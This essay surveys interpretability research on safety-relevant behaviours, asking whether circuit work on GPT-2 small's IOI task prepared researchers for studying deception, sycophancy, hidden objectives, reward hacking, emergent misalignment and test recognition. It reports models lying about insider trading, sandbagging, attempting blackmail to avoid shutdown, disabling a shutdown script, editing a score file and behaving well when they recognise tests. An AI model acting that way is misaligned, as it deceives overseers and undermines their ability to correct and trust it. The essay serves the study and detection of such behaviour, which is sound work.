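Many circuit researchers studied harmless behaviours, such as whether GPT-2 small writes "Mary" or "John", less for their own sake than in the hope of understanding dangerous ones. Above all, they hoped to be able to tell whether an AI system was deceiving the people who built it.

Four safety-relevant behaviours make a fair test of whether the toy cases prepared researchers. A model is strategically deceptive if it tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some result. It is sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. It has a hidden objective if it pursues a goal without admitting it. It is reward hacking if it gets a high score on a test without doing the task the test is supposed to measure, for example by writing code that recognises the test and prints the expected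 answer.

### What the IOI recipe needs

The IOI method relied on a one-token answer, prompts that differed only in the names, an algorithm the researchers could guess, and a model that did the task almost every time. The table shows whether each of the four safety-relevant behaviours meets these requirements.

| Requirement | Deception | Sycophancy | Hidden objective | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
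| One-token answer | Only for yes-or-no questions | Yes, for factual questions | Rarely, since it affects many kinds of reply | No, a hack usually takes several lines of code |
| Matched contrasting prompt | Very hard to write | Easy: change the user's opinion | Hard unless the objective is known | Possible: show or hide the test |
| Known algorithm | No | Partly: find the user's view and repeat it | No | No, there are many ways to cheat |
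| Frequent occurrence | Hard to produce without roleplay | Yes | Yes, in models trained to have one | Yes, in some trained models |

Sycophancy fits the recipe best. A researcher can ask a factual question, include a user's suggestion of a right or wrong answer in the prompt, and see whether the model's answer follows it. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that developers can easily measure sycophancy from a model's replies and can probably reduce it with ordinary training. Evidence from inside the model would be much more valuable for strategic deception than for sycophancy, because a strategically deceptive model might behave well whenever it was being tested.

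Researchers can't write the contrasting prompt for a hidden objective until they know what the objective is. They can instead compare two models rather than two prompts, looking at what changed inside the model between the versions before and after the training that caused the problem.

### Writing the contrasting prompt for a lie

Several studies of deception have used a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot called Alpha. It receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, and sometimes it makes the trade anyway. Its boss then asks whether it had inside information. If the model answers "No", a researcher might want to trace this lie the way the IOI researchers traced "Mary". This would be easiest if the boss asked for a one-word answer, because the researcher could then measure the score for "No" minus the score for "Yes".

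| Change to the scenario | Expected answer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tip | "No", now truthfully | The answer stays the same |
| Tell the model to be honest | "Yes" | The circuit may only show how it follows instructions |
| Let the company allow such trades | "Yes" | There is no longer anything to hide or to be ashamed of |
| Let the boss say she has read the tip | "Yes", if the lie was strategic | A simple learned rule could have the same effect |

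Removing the tip changes the truth and leaves everything else alone, but it may not change the answer, because a model that lies successfully gives the same answer as one that never received the tip. In IOI, changing the names did change the answer, and the researchers found the important heads by seeing which ones could change it back. Here, swapping activations between the two conversations may have no effect on the answer, even in the heads that carry knowledge of the tip.

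The other contrasts do change the answer, but each also changes something besides the lie. For example, if the company allows such trades, a model with a simple habit of denying wrongdoing and a calculating one will both answer "Yes".

The last row in the table adapts a test that Smith and colleagues describe for dogs. A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. A strategic liar should stop denying the trade once the boss has seen the evidence. If the model still says "No", the denial is probably a habit. If it switches to "Yes", that is some evidence of strategy, though the model might have learned to admit whatever the other person already knows. Smith and colleagues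 recommend testing a model's behaviour across many such variations, and no single pair of prompts will be enough.

Two further problems affect every row. The first is that the model may treat the scenario as fiction. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents, and the President asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a scene from a thriller, describing its own rigid posture and unblinking gaze. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but saying false things while playing a role is not an attempt to deceive.

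The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was honest. The IOI researchers did not have to determine what GPT-2 small believed.

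### Detecting deception with one direction

Researchers have had more success at detecting deception than at explaining it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates deceptive responses from honest ones. A linear probe computes

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the activation, and training on labelled examples sets the direction *w* and the constant *b*. A response with a high enough score counts as deceptive. The researchers trained one probe on responses to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on simple roleplay. They then tested whether the probes worked in more realistic scenarios, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests.

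The probes separated deceptive responses from honest ones well. In a random pair of one deceptive and one honest response, the deceptive one scored higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the best probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. One reason for caution is that deception is presumably rare in normal use. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would detect at least 95 of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive.

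This method used a single direction and did not require knowing how the model produces a lie. It is less certain what the direction detects. The insider-trading test is the Alpha scenario, so the doubts about roleplay apply to both the test and the training examples. Bilal Chughtai helped build the probes and also co-wrote the critique with two others.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the labelling problem. Researchers could look for any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also use cases in which the model writes out its intention to deceive before it answers. Those labels are usually clear, but a probe that passed such a test might only detect words about deception, and it could miss a model that had stopped writing down its plans. Smith and colleagues don't rule out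 that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can check this without some confirmed strategic lies to test them on.

### Sycophancy and reasoning backwards

Studies of sycophancy have used attention heads, as the IOI study did, but mostly without tracing a complete circuit. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained probes on the output of individual heads in Google's Gemma-3 and used the results to steer the model. The researchers then compared the 32 heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate. The first group attended mostly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's disagreement, while the second spread its attention more evenly. The researchers suggest this may help explain why steering the heads works.

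Attention patterns alone can be misleading. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model three kinds of sycophantic persona and looked for heads whose attention changed. The attention of one head in layer 26 changed more than any other's under all three, but ablating that head barely affected the output. The head seems to respond to a sycophantic state that the model has already entered. Anyone who has worked on a circuit like IOI would have known to run the ablation, which here prevented the plausible mistake of treating the head as a cause of the sycophancy.

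Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit for one kind of excessive agreement. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate internally, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote out its working as if it were doing the calculation, and gave the cosine as 0.8. The attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer. Features for the "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 divided by 5, which led to 0.8. When the researchers weakened these features, the model moved away from 0.8, and when they changed the user's answer, its working changed to fit.

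Circuit analysis succeeded here on a behaviour that matters, a model giving written reasoning that did not match how it had reached its answer. The case also meets nearly all the requirements of the IOI recipe, with a short numerical answer, a hint that is easy to change and a procedure that a person could guess. Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess before they began, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work without one. The graph also could not show why the model attended to the user's hint, which is arguably the sycophantic part.

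Researchers have studied refusal in similar ways. They have found that a few directions in a model's activations largely explain whether it declines a request, and they have traced parts of the underlying circuits on single prompts. The directions have been easier to use than the circuits, which are complicated even for one prompt.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built an AI safety "model organism" to test auditing methods on a problem whose answer they knew. They trained a model on documents about a fictional study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's replies during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as for recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also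 learned to satisfy others without being directly trained to.

Four teams that did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send messages to the model. Sparse autoencoders helped, but so did methods that don't examine the model's internals, and searching the data by meaning was a simple alternative that worked well. Access to the data may have mattered as much as access to the activations.

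Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in the same model, already knowing its objective. They found a feature that fired on text about the fictional study. It also fired in all 100 short exchanges between a human and an assistant, whatever the subject, but in only one when they removed the dialogue format. They concluded that training had made the objective part of the model's representation of itself as an assistant.

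The researchers then tested whether this feature and several related ones affected the model's behaviour. After listing some law schools, the model mentioned calling the emergency services in 42% of replies and urged the user to vote in another 56% or so. Both are among the preferences in the documents. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

When someone asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the features for its hidden objective contributed only weakly. Ordinary cooking features had stronger, direct paths to the answer. Training had rewarded chocolate so often that the model had apparently learned it as a habit. Reversing the objective's features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the habit and the objective both played a part.

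The circuit helped to distinguish a reflex from a strategy, as Smith and colleagues want researchers to do. A behavioural test would have shown chocolate in the soup in either case. Smith and colleagues' warning about model organisms still applies, because training a model to misbehave does not show what it believes or intends, and a problem that arises by itself might look different from one that researchers created.

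### The features behind emergent misalignment

Researchers discovered by accident that training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave badly in general, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When they then asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Training on bad advice about health, law and several other subjects had much the same effect.

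This team at OpenAI compared the model before and after the bad training.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, and ran both versions of the model on 44 test questions.
2. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and graded the replies for misalignment.
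4. They kept the ten features that controlled the behaviour most strongly, then read the texts that activated each one to work out what it represented.

The most effective feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on text by or about morally bad characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. It was also active in every misaligned model they examined. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code.

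The researchers used a feature dictionary and steering, with a behavioural test to choose between features. They did not trace a circuit from car advice to the toxic persona, and they didn't need one to predict or suppress the effect. In a follow-up, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) again used sparse autoencoder features to examine misaligned replies.

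Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the comparison in several models and manually sorted the features that had changed most. Most had no apparent connection with misalignment and tracked things like conversation structure. Among the rest, features for sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active in every model, and features for empathy and refusal became less active. Examining only the features that seemed relevant would have made the result look clearer than it was.

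*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant directions exist before any bad training. The researchers extracted them from a model that had not been misaligned, intervened on them, and compared the effect with that of random directions. If this is right, training on bad car advice activates something the model learned from its original training text. It would also explain why researchers have found nearly the same direction across different narrow tasks and separately trained models.

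### Internal evidence in audits of released models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The audits behind these cards have begun to use evidence from inside the model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Changing one direction was again enough to alter the behaviour, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than a simple steering vector.

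Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, have since developed a way to list words that a model is disposed to say but has not said. They call it the Jacobian lens. It starts from the average effect of a small change in the residual stream at one layer, *h*, on the stream at the final layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, at this position or a later one) / ∂*h*

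The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J* and then convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does at the end. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activation tends to make the model more likely to say, now or later, across many contexts.

The researchers applied the lens to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is also having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the top words included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still refused in the great majority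 of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour.

Other cases come from Anthropic's audits of newer models. The Opus 4.5 system card discusses an exchange in which the model ignored some alarming search results. The lens gave "fake" and "injection" at that point, which suggests that the model had recognised the results as planted. In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its 2026 release, the model once improved a system's score by editing the file that recorded it, and the lens gave "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers. An auditor could see the edit in the transcript, but the lens added evidence that the model had represented it as manipulation, which helps to distinguish cheating from an innocent mistake.

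Gurnee and colleagues also tested two model organisms. The first had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared near the start of its replies, but almost never in a normal model's. These words already appeared after the model had read documents about cheating, before any training had rewarded it for cheating, so they may show either that a model has absorbed an idea or that it intends to act on it. In the second, the chocolate-loving model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared even when the user asked for a simple multiplication. The researchers knew which words to count, but an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

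All these readings are closer to a list of clues than to a circuit. The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that it might not detect a well-practised bad habit. The individual transcripts also don't show how often the lens would raise a false alarm or miss a real problem in an audit where nobody knew the answer.

### The pragmatic turn

By 2025, some of the people who had done most to promote circuit research were changing their priorities. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' messages, especially in messages unlike the training examples. Linear probes did better and took less compute, and the team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simpler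 methods did about as well as autoencoders on several tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the DeepMind team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work on problems that bear directly on the safety of future AI. It said each project should have a task that shows whether it is making progress, and that researchers should try the simplest methods first. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, and thought it would have made faster progress if it had judged them by such tasks instead of by reconstruction error and sparsity. It was unclear what a somewhat lower error meant in practice.

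One of its examples could be explained without access to the model's activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its work, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown did, the model always complied, so there was no self-preservation drive for a circuit to explain.

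Other evidence is more favourable to autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that they are better suited to finding concepts researchers had not thought of than to acting on ones they already have in mind. This fits the cases above fairly well. Probes and steering vectors were enough for lies and test recognition, where researchers knew what to look for, while a dictionary helped to find the toxic persona and the hidden objective. The DeepMind team holds much the same view. Jørgensen and Hansen report in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that autoencoders can also beat simple baselines at steering, although earlier tests had suggested otherwise.

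One critic of the pragmatic turn, commenting on the DeepMind post, asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before developing them, and counting only effects within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that judging work by whether it beats simple methods on a task favours work that does so, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Another commenter welcomed the change and quoted Kuhn, who wrote that paradigms win acceptance by solving problems that a field considers acute.

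The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue with it, but argues that too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it. The results so far can't settle this judgement about how to divide people's time. Sparse autoencoders illustrate both sides. They came out of basic research on superposition and helped find the toxic persona, but for a long time before that the usual measures gave little idea of what they were good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) presents the change as checking ideas against today's models. In an interview with Wiblin a few months earlier, he had already given up hope of a complete explanation and was relying on a partial one, used alongside other safeguards.

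### Tools, skills and findings

Whether the toy cases were good preparation depends on what one expects to carry over. The table covers the tools.

| Problem | What did most of the work | What the researchers knew at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in test scenarios | One direction | Which training examples to call deceptive |
| Working backwards from a user's answer | A circuit | The likely procedure |
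| Hidden objective, blind audit | A feature dictionary, prompting and data searches | Not the objective |
| Hidden objective, later study | A circuit and a feature dictionary | The objective |
| Emergent misalignment | A feature dictionary | The bad behaviour |
| Recognising tests | One direction | That the model often recognised them |
| Resisting shutdown | Reading its reasoning and changing the prompt | The bad behaviour |

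Circuit analysis contributed more than other methods only where researchers already had a good idea of the answer. It confirmed and refined an explanation, while methods that took less effort found the problem. Seven cases are too few to make this a rule, and Lindsey and colleagues picked theirs from the minority of prompts on which their method had worked. But we would expect this pattern from the IOI method, which begins with a hypothesis. The more general tools have transferred better to safety work. Researchers still ablate a component to see whether it matters and alter an activation to test what it represents, though they now do this more often to single directions than to chains of attention heads.

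Gains in skill are harder to measure. Some researchers did move from toy behaviours to safety-relevant ones. Alex Makelov, who had warned that an intervention can work through a dormant pathway, took part in OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, and Chughtai studied both factual recall and the reliability of circuit scores before he worked on deception. The DeepMind team says that its members' skills and research taste carry over well to safety problems, but it is judging its own training, and nobody has compared these researchers with equally able ones who learned on other problems. The most plausible benefit is the habit of checking an attractive explanation against ablations and random controls. This habit matters a great deal in diagnosis, where researchers care most about a model's failures, because a circuit that matched GPT-2 small's right answers missed most of its wrong ones.

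The findings themselves have carried over least. The explanations of the toxic persona and the hidden objective use the older idea from *Zoom In* that a network represents properties as directions, rather than induction heads or name movers. That idea has turned out to apply to a model's persona as well as to curves. The DeepMind team now excludes both GPT-2 small and specially built model organisms from its list of generally useful subjects, because their quirks may not appear in the most capable systems. The team adds that most safety research on today's models, including its own, is valuable mainly for showing which methods work. On that view, the detailed wiring of the IOI circuit did not need to carry over for the research to be useful.
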